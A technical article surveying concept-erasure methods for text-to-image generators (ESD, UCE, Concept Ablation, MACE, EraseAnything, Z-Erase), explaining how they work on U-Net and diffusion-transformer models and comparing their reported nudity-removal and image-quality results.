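# Concept Erasure Beyond U-Net Diffusion Models

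## What is concept erasure, and what did the first methods assume?

Concept erasure modifies a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a particular person's face. Its two goals are removal, which means that the concept stops appearing even when a user asks for it by name, and preservation, which means that the model still draws everything else as well as before. These goals conflict because concepts share features, so removing Van Gogh's style too thoroughly may also remove parts of other painters' styles.

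Concept erasure overlaps with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training samples, usually for privacy. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish erasure from unlearning because erasure targets a concept, which the model may have learned from an unknown number of images that nobody has to identify.

Demand for concept erasure comes mainly from open models, whose weights anyone can download. The first release of Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model on which most of this research began, included a filter that blocked explicit images. Anyone with the code could disable it, and a tutorial from August 2022 promised to show how in five seconds. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*,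 Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested the retrained model on 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images. It still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that every creator should be able to opt out at any time. Retraining a large model for each such request is impractical.

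Editing a finished model's weights takes minutes, and anyone who copies the weights file also gets the edit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists a family of attacks that recover erased concepts by optimising the prompt or its numerical encoding. Gandikota and colleagues therefore overstated the protection when they wrote that users cannot circumvent the edit even with full access to the parameters.

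### From prompt to picture in a U-Net model

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 are latent diffusion models, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder can expand a latent back into pixels. Generation starts with a latent of random noise. A U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, estimates the noise in the current latent, and a sampling rule removes part of it. After about 50 rounds, the decoder turns the clean latent into an image.

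The prompt enters from the side. A text encoder called CLIP, trained to match images with captions, converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors $c$, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The U-Net looks these up in its cross-attention layers. Each location in the image forms a query $Q$ from its own features, and each text token supplies a key $K = W_K c$ and a value $V = W_V c$. The layer then computes

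$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. A location whose query matches the key for "car" receives mostly the value for "car". In Stable Diffusion 1 the prompt has no other way into the picture, which is why the two matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ attracted so much attention from people who wanted to break the link between a word and its image.

On its own the network follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the condition at random from some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time the sampler runs the network both ways and extrapolates:

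$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)].$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one number in the grid the prediction is 0.2 without text and 1.0 with text. At a common scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 6.2, far beyond the prediction with text.

### Three founding methods

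Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for the field and are still used as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) includes all three in its comparisons.

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, runs classifier-free guidance backwards and trains the result into the weights. It needs no images, only the name of the concept. At each training step the model under edit partly denoises a latent with the concept as its prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise twice, once without text ($\epsilon_{\text{none}}$) and once with the concept as its prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{concept}}$), and the two predictions combine into the negative-guidance target:

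$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}).$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the edited model's prediction for the concept and this target. With the numbers from above and a strength $\eta$ of 1, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (1.0 − 0.2) = −0.6. Once the edited model matches this target, its prediction is 0.8 below the prediction without text instead of 0.8 above it, so naming the concept steers the picture away from that concept. A strength of 3 would make the target −2.2.

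ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights and suits concepts that depend on a word in the prompt, such as an artist's name. ESD-u trains everything except the cross-attention weights. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed features of other artists' styles.

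ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the missing concept. In Concept Ablation, Kumari and colleagues let the user choose a replacement, called the anchor concept. It is normally a broader category, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat or generic paintings for Van Gogh. They generate 1,000 images from anchor prompts, add noise, and train the model so that its prediction for "photo of a Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "photo of a cat" on the same noisy image. If the anchor prediction in the running example were 0.7, the target concept's prediction would move from 1.0 to 0.7 and stop there. A second loss term preserves the model's predictions for the anchor, since the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and training on the first can damage the second. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues also tried changing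 only the text embedding, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could then bring the concept back, and training the cross-attention layers was more robust to such mistakes.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, exploit the fact that keys and values are a single matrix multiplication away from the text embedding. Replacing one concept with another is then a least-squares problem, of the same kind as fitting a line. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to edit, each with an embedding $c_i$ and a replacement $c_i^*$, and let $P$ be the set of concepts to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

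$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

The first sum sends each target to the output of its replacement, and the second holds the preserved concepts where they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}}c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

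The same formula applies to $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the edit takes less than a minute. It might map an artist's name to "art", and "nudity" to the empty prompt. The objective in *Empty SPACE* (2026) has a third term, which aids preservation and guarantees that the inverse exists.

Many later methods go back to training, but they freeze the original weights and learn a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to them. A 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix has a million entries. A rank-4 LoRA adds the product of a 1,000-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-1,000 matrix to it, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. MACE (2024) trains one LoRA per concept and merges up to 100 of them with a closed-form step. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA to edit much newer image and video models.

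### How researchers measure the two goals

The standard test of nudity removal is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the set of 4,703 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 2.0 did poorly. Users of image generators wrote the prompts, and many contain no explicit term. The tester generates one image per prompt and runs NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, on the images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 hits, a NudeNet rate of about 17%. ESD-u at strength 1 cut them to 134, just under 3%. Gandikota and colleagues found enough false alarms for male genitalia that they checked that category by hand.

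For objects, such as a church, a standard image classifier can detect whether the object still appears in a picture. For styles, the ESD experiments used 13 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12. Despite its name, the "erasure success rate" that Kim and Qi define is the share of images in which a classifier still detects the concept, so a lower rate is better.

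Two scores dominate the measurement of preservation, usually on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, as an image-recognition network encodes them, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption, and higher is better. Together they can locate a breaking point. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists with UCE and watched the scores:

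| Artists erased with UCE | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |

Smaller damage may not show up in either FID or the CLIP score. Removing nudity with ESD-u at strength 1 left the CLIP score almost unchanged (0.1585 against 0.1592) and improved FID, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity, but it lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. The edit erased 83% of nudity cases at strength 1. At strength 3 it erased 88% and lowered object accuracy by 14%, and at strength 10 it erased 92% and lowered object accuracy by 34%. Absolute CLIP scores also mean little across papers, since unedited Stable Diffusion gets 0.16 on COCO captions in the ESD experiments and 31 in those for UCE.

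### What the early methods took for granted

All three methods came out of work on Stable Diffusion's U-Net, and its design shaped them in six ways.

- Text reaches the image through separate cross-attention layers. UCE edits nothing else, ESD-x trains nothing else, and ESD-u is defined by leaving them out.
- The text encoder is CLIP, and a concept is a word or short phrase with an embedding of its own. For a phrase of several tokens, UCE lines up the last token of the target with the last token of the replacement.
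- The model takes many denoising steps. ESD and Concept Ablation train on latents at many noise levels, and the correction accumulates over a run of dozens of steps.
- Guidance happens outside the network. ESD builds its target from the gap between a prediction with text and one without, so the model has to supply both.
- A prompt is the only input. Cutting the tie between a word and its image is enough only if the concept arrives as words.
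- The output is a single still image. None of the losses or scores takes account of time.

No method depends on all six assumptions. Concept Ablation compares two predictions, which could in principle be done in any network that makes predictions from a prompt, and UCE never runs the denoising process. The six rest on a more general assumption, which Xie and colleagues call disentanglement, that a concept occupies a partly separate region of the model's internal representations. Otherwise, no local edit could remove the concept without harming the rest.

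### Flow matching and the newer generators

The training objective has changed as well. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy sample should move, along paths that the designer chooses. Diffusion paths curve and can overshoot the final image before turning back, so a sampler can follow a straight path at constant speed in fewer steps. Stable Diffusion 3 uses straight paths. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), a clean latent $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ mix as $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. If one clean value is 2 and its noise value is −1, the halfway point is 0.5 and the velocity is −3 throughout. Going from noise back to the image reverses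 the sign, and −1 + 3 = 2. Real paths bend a little because many pairs of image and noise pass through the same point, and the network can only learn their average velocity there, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains.

ESD's negative-guidance formula can be adapted to flow-matching models. On a straight path the noise equals $z_t + (1-t)v$, where $v$ is the velocity, so the difference between two noise predictions is $(1-t)$ times the difference between two velocities. The negative-guidance target therefore keeps its form with velocities in place of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) sets out an ESD loss of this kind, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes ESD among its baselines for flow-matching models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a flow-matching sampler, which is true of ESD's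 original code but not of the formula. However, Fan and colleagues report that ESD and UCE generalise poorly to Flux, a large open flow-matching model.

Architecture poses greater obstacles. Diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace cross-attention with joint attention over text and image tokens, and add a large language encoder, T5. *ConceptAttention* (2025) groups these two together as flow models with a shared transformer design. Few-step models generate an image in about one to four steps, and some have guidance built into their weights. Autoregressive generators select image tokens one at a time from a learned visual vocabulary and never predict noise, which is why *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules out MACE for them. Video generators process a clip as one long sequence of tokens across space and time, so a concept can persist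 or reappear across frames. Models that accept a reference image let users introduce a concept without naming it. Unified models both generate and interpret images, and a concept erased from their generated images may remain in their answers about images.

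## Why do U-Net methods fail on diffusion transformers?

The first erasure methods relied on cross-attention layers, which diffusion transformers replace with joint attention. Several groups have adapted these methods to other weights. The adapted versions remove celebrities and cartoon characters well but are much less effective at removing nudity. In Z-Image, a newer open diffusion transformer with 6 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning reduces the images to noise.

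### How joint attention works

Cross-attention takes its queries from the image and its keys and values from the text. Joint attention treats the two alike:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per text token. The transformer cuts the noisy latent into small patches, two by two in Stable Diffusion 3, and turns each patch into an image token. Linear layers bring both kinds of token to the same length.
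2. Every token forms a query, a key and a value.
3. The layer joins all the tokens into one sequence and compares every query with every key.
4. Each token takes up a weighted mixture of all the values and moves on to the next block.

The comparison in step 3 produces a square attention map, which Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, write as a two-by-two block matrix:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\begin{bmatrix} Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{img}}^T & Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{txt}}^T \\ Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{img}}^T & Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{txt}}^T \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

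Each row shows where one token gets its information, and each column shows how much other tokens draw on one token. In the top blocks, image tokens draw on other image tokens (left) and text tokens (right). In the bottom blocks, text tokens draw on image tokens (left) and other text tokens (right).

In the top-right block, image tokens attend to text tokens, as they did in the U-Net's cross-attention. Suppose that one location in a picture of a red car gives 0.6 of its attention to other image tokens, 0.3 to "car" and 0.1 to "red". Cross-attention with the same scores would normalize over the words alone, giving 0.75 to "car" and 0.25 to "red", which is the same three-to-one ratio.

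The bottom-left block has no counterpart in a U-Net. It lets the vector for "car" absorb information from the partly denoised image, so the vector changes with each transformer block and each denoising step.

Transformer designs differ in how they compute the queries, keys and values. A dual-stream block has one set of matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for text tokens and another for image tokens, and the two kinds of token interact only in the attention map. A single-stream block uses the same matrices for both. Stable Diffusion 3 is a dual-stream model. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports that Flux has 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0 use only single-stream blocks, and Jiang and colleagues knew of no other public models that did so when they ran their experiments.

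### Finding a word and blocking it

The top-right block still links each word to places in the picture, so researchers can see where a word acts. Jiang and colleagues gave Z-Image the prompt "A girl with a wristwatch on her hand amid cherry blossoms" and plotted the attention each word received. The attention was concentrated in different regions for different words. Fan and colleagues had found similar maps in Flux.

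This suggests that a concept can be erased with very little computation by setting the unwanted word's column of the attention map to zero, so that no other token receives information from that word. Both groups tried this, and it works for plain prompts.

Blocking a concept's tokens fails when the wording changes slightly. In Z-Image, "Applee" still produced an apple and "Eiffle" still produced the Eiffel Tower, while "soccerrs" and "Nikke" evaded the same block in Flux. A misspelt word splits into different tokens, so the rule no longer matches it, but the text encoder still conveys enough of the meaning for the model to draw the concept. Neighbouring words may also carry part of the concept, since text tokens exchange information inside the encoder and again inside the transformer.

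Jiang and colleagues measured the weakness on 285 prompts for nudity. Unedited Z-Image produced nudity for 83.15% of them, and zeroing the column reduced this to 21.75%. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that rewrites prompts to get past safety measures, raised the rate to 82.81%. The same attack raised the rate for EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method designed for Flux, from 14.38% to 26.67% on the same model. Column-zeroing also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs an open model can switch it off, as they could with the first Stable Diffusion's filter.

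### What each method loses

The new architecture hampers UCE most. UCE solves for a matrix that maps a known text vector to a chosen output. In a U-Net, it can do this in every cross-attention layer because each one receives the encoder's vectors directly. In a diffusion transformer, the inner blocks receive text tokens that earlier blocks have altered, so UCE has no fixed input to solve for. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that UCE cannot edit these inner blocks at all.

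Following a suggestion from its developers, Grebe and colleagues moved UCE to two linear layers at the input of Flux, which still receive raw encoder output. One converts each T5 vector from 4,096 numbers to 3,072, and the other takes the output of CLIP. They could not adapt UCE to Stable Diffusion 3 even this way, because that model combines the T5 and CLIP vectors before projecting them.

Only one of MACE's three stages carries over to diffusion transformers. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes MACE as starting with a closed-form edit of cross-attention that clears traces of the concept from the surrounding words. LoRAs then lower the attention that the target phrase receives in the image region where the object appears, and a closed-form merger comes last. The two closed-form stages face the same obstacle as UCE. The LoRA stage carries over because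 it needs only a map of attention between words and image regions, which joint attention still provides.

ESD's rule for choosing which weights to train doesn't carry over to Flux, which has no separate cross-attention layers. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u trains only the other weights. *Concept Score Relearning* adapts ESD-u by training Flux's attention weights, which is nearly the reverse of the original method.

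Most groups have chosen to modify the dual-stream blocks, where text has its own matrices. Fan and colleagues train the text queries and keys there for their own method, which includes an ESD loss. Grebe and colleagues apply ESD itself in the same blocks and also train the image queries and keys, using a rank-16 LoRA with about 7.5 million trainable parameters in a 12-billion-parameter model. Queries and keys determine how much attention a token receives, while values determine what it contributes. Both approaches therefore change how strongly a word acts but not its values, whereas UCE and ESD-x changed the values in Stable Diffusion.

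The settings vary as much as the locations. *SHIFT* (2026), which uses ESD and UCE as baselines on Flux, trains ESD for 1,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.00001. Grebe and colleagues use 500 iterations for nudity and a learning rate 100 times higher. For UCE, *SHIFT* lists three words to erase ("nudity", "nude" and "naked") and three phrases about clothing to preserve, while Grebe and colleagues erase only the word "nudity" and specify nothing to preserve. "ESD on Flux" and "UCE on Flux" therefore each refer to several different edits.

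### Is ESD incompatible with flow matching?

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) excludes ESD from its Flux experiments because ESD works on predicted noise, while a flow-matching model predicts a velocity.

But the negative-guidance target keeps its form when the model predicts velocities instead of noise. Fan et al., Jiang et al. and Grebe et al. all write the ESD loss with velocities, and *SHIFT* runs the official ESD code on Flux. The loss also works in practice. When Grebe et al. used ESD to erase Albert Einstein from Flux, a classifier recognised him in 1 of 100 images, down from all 100. For the cartoon character Stitch in Stable Diffusion 3, the count fell from 100 to 6.

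Zhang and colleagues similarly report finding no direct support for pruning methods in flow-matching models. *Concept Score Relearning* nevertheless ports one such method to Flux: ConceptPrune, which disables neurons associated with a concept. It acts on 16 feed-forward layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 76 in Flux, where each dual-stream block has one such layer for text and one for the image, and each single-stream block has one for both.

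The narrower objection that U-Net methods cannot be applied directly to diffusion transformers holds up better. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) makes this objection to using ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, because these models lack explicit cross-attention and add T5 to CLIP. These differences affect where to edit the model, but the loss functions of ESD and Concept Ablation remain usable, and the same paper adapts both methods to Flux.

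### How well the ported methods work

Braun and colleagues used ESD and UCE to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model, and Flux, a diffusion transformer. They then generated images from the 931 I2P prompts labelled as sexual and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still gave 197 detections after ESD and 83 after UCE, while Flux gave 275 after ESD and 245 after UCE.

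These counts have no baseline, but other experiments suggest that Flux generates less nudity than Stable Diffusion before any editing. On all 4,703 I2P prompts, Fan and colleagues counted 605 detections for unedited Flux, compared with 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the 2023 ESD experiments. The two groups may have set their detectors differently, but these figures give no evidence that Flux generated more nudity to begin with.

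The tests by Grebe and colleagues do include the unedited model and cover several kinds of concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which an automatic detector found the erased concept.

| Concept and prompts | Unedited Flux | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P prompts | 20.20 | 17.62 | 18.69 |
| Nudity, simple prompts | 77 | 56 | 73 |
| Bloody gore, varied prompts | 83.93 | 73.68 | 79.83 |
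| Bloody gore, simple prompts | 100 | 4 | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Stitch | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On the 931 I2P prompts, ESD reduced the number of images with nudity from 188 to 164, and UCE reduced it to 174. Both methods removed Einstein and Stitch almost completely. ESD did more damage to the model's ability to draw other people. After ESD erased Einstein, the model drew three politicians recognisably in 55% of images on average, compared with 77% after UCE.

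The results for gore suggest that part of the difference lies in the wording. The simple prompts contain the exact erased phrase, "bloody gore", and ESD suppresses nearly all of them. The varied prompts describe bloody scenes in other ways, and most of them still produce gore. The simple nudity prompts, by contrast, ask for a "naked person", while the erased word was "nudity". Wording cannot be the whole explanation, though, because when Grebe and colleagues erased the longer phrase "nudity naked erotic sexual", ESD's rate on the simple prompts fell only from 56% to 46%, and UCE's rose from 73% to 75%. Nudity can also result from many different descriptions, unlike a character such as "Stitch", whose name refers to one thing with a fixed appearance.

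Ordinary objects fall in between. Zhang and colleagues used UCE at Flux's entrance layers to erase ten of them, one at a time. A classifier still recognised the erased object in 23.9% of images on average, compared with 7.8% when they used UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of the ten objects, including the parachute and the French horn, disappeared completely, but the church survived in 63% of images, the gas pump in 73% and the golf ball in 76%. Zhang and colleagues' own formula edits the same kind of layer and reduces the average to 1.0%, so the entrance layers are not the limiting factor.

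Grebe and colleagues found that UCE hardly reduced nudity and changed ordinary pictures less than any other method they tested, but Fan and colleagues measured much larger effects. In their test on all of I2P, nudity detections on Flux fell from 605 to 506 with ESD-x, 312 with ESD-u, 256 with MACE and 173 with UCE. UCE also raised FID from 21.32 to 30.71 and lowered the CLIP score from 30.87 to 24.56. The two groups must have applied UCE edits of very different strength, so neither result is enough to determine what UCE can do on Flux.

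In a rough comparison across architectures, ESD-u removed 48% of nudity detections on Flux in the test by Fan and colleagues and 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the original ESD experiments.

### Collapse in single-stream models

Methods ported to Flux at least leave a working model. But when Jiang and colleagues applied ESD and EraseAnything directly to Z-Image, the model produced noise no matter which layers they trained.

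They attribute the collapse to the matrices that text and image tokens share. Suppose a single weight of 0.5 multiplies a text value of 2 and an image value of 3, giving 1.0 and 1.5. If training lowers the weight to 0.1 to suppress a word, the text result falls to 0.2, but the image result also falls, to 0.3. In a dual-stream block, the image would have its own weight, and its result would stay at 1.5.

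Shared weights are probably not the whole explanation, because ESD-u also trains layers that process the image, including the U-Net's convolutions, and this damages Stable Diffusion 1.4 only moderately. Still, an experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the idea that changes to how image tokens are processed cause the collapse. They added a gate that applies the LoRA only to text tokens, so image tokens still pass through the original matrices. With the gate, the old methods ran on Z-Image without causing a collapse.

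The methods then behaved much as they had on Flux. Unedited Z-Image produced 649 nudity detections on the full I2P set. ESD-x reduced these to 381, ESD-u to 362 (a 44% cut), and MACE to 199. UCE reduced them the most, to 157, but again did serious harm to ordinary generation, lowering the CLIP score on everyday captions from 31.47 to 21.66.

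## How can a flow-matching transformer be retrained to forget a concept?

Methods designed for flow-matching transformers keep much of ESD's procedure. A frozen copy of the model supplies a target, and training adjusts a LoRA so that the edited model's predictions for the unwanted concept move towards this target. The newer methods add a penalty on attention, limit damage to other concepts, or train on whole sampling runs and finished images. In their developers' tests, they remove much more nudity than ESD does. Independent tests support this for EraseFlow but not for EraseAnything.

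### The losses in EraseAnything

EraseAnything (2025) was the first method of this kind designed for Flux. EraseAnything++, by Fan and colleagues, keeps the same losses but changes how training balances them. The LoRA on the text queries and keys makes up less than 0.01% of the model's parameters.

Two losses remove the concept. One is the velocity form of the ESD loss, with a strength $\eta$ of 2.

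The other is the attention-map penalty. It adds up all the attention that flows to the concept's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{i \in \text{concept}} \sum_{r} A_{r,i},$$

where $A_{r,i}$ is the share of its attention that token $r$ gives to concept token $i$. If a patch of the image gives 0.3 of its attention to "nude", the patch contributes 0.3 to the loss. Training lowers that share, and since each row of the map sums to 1, the attention moves to other tokens. Unlike zeroing the column, the penalty changes the weights that produce the attention. Fan and colleagues also shuffle the words of the prompt during training, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore a fixed position in the sentence.

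Two more losses are meant to protect everything else. The simpler one keeps the edited model's predicted velocity for a preserved concept close to the original model's. For example, when the target is "nude" in "a nude girl", the prediction for "girl" should stay the same.

A loss of that kind covers only the concepts someone has listed, and artistic styles or relationships between people are hard to list in full. Fan and colleagues therefore add a reverse self-contrastive loss. It works on attention features from the early, noisy steps:

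1. A dictionary tool supplies a synonym of the target, such as "naked" for "nude", and a language model supplies three unrelated concepts.
2. Each of these replaces the target word in the prompt, and the model runs a denoising step for each version from the same noise.
3. Training pulls the attention features of "nude" towards those of the unrelated concepts and pushes them away from those of "naked".

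Ordinary contrastive training would do the reverse and bring synonyms together. However, the formula in the paper has the wrong sign for the stated aim. It defines the loss as the logarithm of the similarity to the unrelated concepts divided by the similarity to the synonym, so minimising it would pull "nude" towards "naked".

### A limit on the damage to other concepts

Removal and preservation often require opposing changes to the weights. EraseAnything handled this conflict with two-level optimisation, which nests one problem inside another. EraseAnything++ instead uses a constrained form of multi-objective optimisation, which means training on several conflicting goals at once. Each update reduces the removal loss as fast as possible while letting the preservation loss rise by no more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ per unit of step size.

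Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the removal loss and $g_p$ the gradient of the preservation loss. Training subtracts a small multiple of a direction $d$ from the weights, and $d$ solves

$$\max_d \; g_e \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_p \cdot d \ge -\varepsilon.$$

The solution is the removal gradient plus a correction:

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-g_e \cdot g_p - \varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2}\right).$$

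Suppose there are only two weights, with $g_e = (2, -1)$, $g_p = (0, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The gradients conflict because $g_e \cdot g_p = -1$, so $\lambda = (1 - 0.2)/1 = 0.8$ and the direction becomes $(2, -0.2)$. The first weight, which has no effect on preservation, moves as far as before, while the harmful movement of the second shrinks to a fifth of its original size. If the conflict were smaller than the tolerance, $\lambda$ would be 0 and the update would follow the removal gradient alone.

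Computing $\lambda$ exactly takes a separate gradient for each loss, which doubles the cost of training. EraseAnything++ and Z-Erase, the method of Jiang and colleagues for single-stream models, both estimate it from the change in the preservation loss. The loop in Z-Erase runs as follows:

1. Subtract the current preservation loss from its value one update earlier, divide the result by the learning rate $\alpha$, and add $\varepsilon$.
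2. Multiply this number by a step size $\beta$ and subtract it from $\lambda$, which starts at 0.
3. Draw a batch of concepts to erase and a batch to preserve, and compute both losses.
4. Add the removal loss to $\lambda$ times the preservation loss, and update the LoRA with a single gradient of the sum.

Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, $\beta$ to 0.1 and, for nudity, $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. If the preservation loss rises by 0.0001 in one update, step 1 gives −0.1 + 0.001 = −0.099, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.0099. If the loss doesn't change, $\lambda$ falls by 0.0001. The preservation loss therefore gains weight when training starts to damage what the model should retain, and slowly loses weight when the loss is stable.

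Jiang and colleagues derive a bound on the total damage, which grows with the number of updates, the learning rate and $\varepsilon$. The bound applies to the preservation loss, so it covers only the concepts included in that loss. The derivation also assumes that every update meets the constraint, but the loop reacts only after the loss has changed.

Fan and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones by erasing 50 celebrities from Flux and preserving 50 others. They used CLIP to score how well the images matched each name, so a good method scores low on the erased group and high on the preserved group.

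| How training combines the losses | Erased celebrities | Preserved celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preservation weight of 0.1 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| Fixed preservation weight of 10 | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| PCGrad, a general multi-objective method | 24.1 | 28.5 |
| MGDA, a general multi-objective method | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| EraseAnything++ | 20.1 | 28.2 |

PCGrad and MGDA treat the two goals symmetrically and favor updates that help both, so they remove the concept conservatively. The comparison with fixed weights is less convincing. The two weights differ by a factor of 100, and Fan and colleagues report no results for weights between them, so a well-chosen fixed weight might do nearly as well.

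The new optimiser also improved nudity erasure only modestly. On the full I2P set, EraseAnything cut Flux's nudity detections from 605 to 199, and EraseAnything++ cut them to 182. Their FIDs were 21.75 and 21.67, both close to the unedited model's 21.32. A clearer advantage of EraseAnything++ is that users can adjust the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to trade image quality for stronger erasure. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 reduced detections from 236 to 160 but increased FID from 21.43 to 22.83. At 0.1, EraseAnything++ left 171 detections, two fewer than UCE in the same test, with an FID of 22.04 compared with UCE's 30.71.

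Other groups found EraseAnything much weaker. It cut detections by 67% in the test by Fan and colleagues. Grebe and colleagues ran the publicly released version on the 931 sexual I2P prompts and found nudity in 17.73% of images, a cut of only 12% from unedited Flux's 20.20%. Plain ESD left nudity in 17.62%. Both groups used NudeNet with the same threshold. Fan and colleagues count body parts rather than images, and their total includes armpits, bellies and feet, but this doesn't account for the gap. EraseAnything's detections still fall by two thirds, from 228 to 76, if only buttocks, breasts and genitals count.

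### Z-Erase: training the text side of a shared model

Z-Erase avoids the collapse of Z-Image with the gate that limits the LoRA to text tokens. If $H$ holds the vectors of all tokens, $W$ is a shared weight matrix and $\Delta W$ is the LoRA, the layer computes

$$H' = HW + S_T H\,\Delta W.$$

The matrix $S_T$ has ones on its diagonal for text tokens and zeros for image tokens, so text tokens pass through $W + \Delta W$ and image tokens through $W$ alone. The generated image still changes because image tokens attend to the text tokens' altered keys and values.

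The gate covers the query, key and value matrices. Jiang and colleagues tried training the feed-forward weights instead, but this had almost no effect on the concept.

Because of the gate, an erased model can't be published without its original weight matrices. Merging a normal LoRA overwrites them, but a gated LoRA can't be merged because image tokens still need the original $W$. A user can therefore recover the unedited model by running the text tokens through the original matrices too.

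Within the gate, Z-Erase trains with the velocity form of the ESD loss, the attention-map penalty and a preservation loss that covers the empty prompt as well as the listed concepts. It uses no contrastive loss. Training takes 1,000 updates and about 35 minutes per concept on one GPU, compared with 20 minutes for plain fine-tuning.

The main test used Z-Image Turbo and all 4,703 I2P prompts, with FID and CLIP scores from 10,000 COCO captions.

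| Method on Z-Image Turbo | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.63 | 31.10 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |

Z-Erase comes within four nudity detections of UCE and barely changes ordinary images. EraseAnything preserves them about as well but leaves nearly twice as much nudity. All the fine-tuned baselines used Z-Erase's gate, so differences between them and Z-Erase come from the losses and the optimiser. For violence, Z-Erase cut flagged images from 1,086 to 324, the lowest count of any method in the test.

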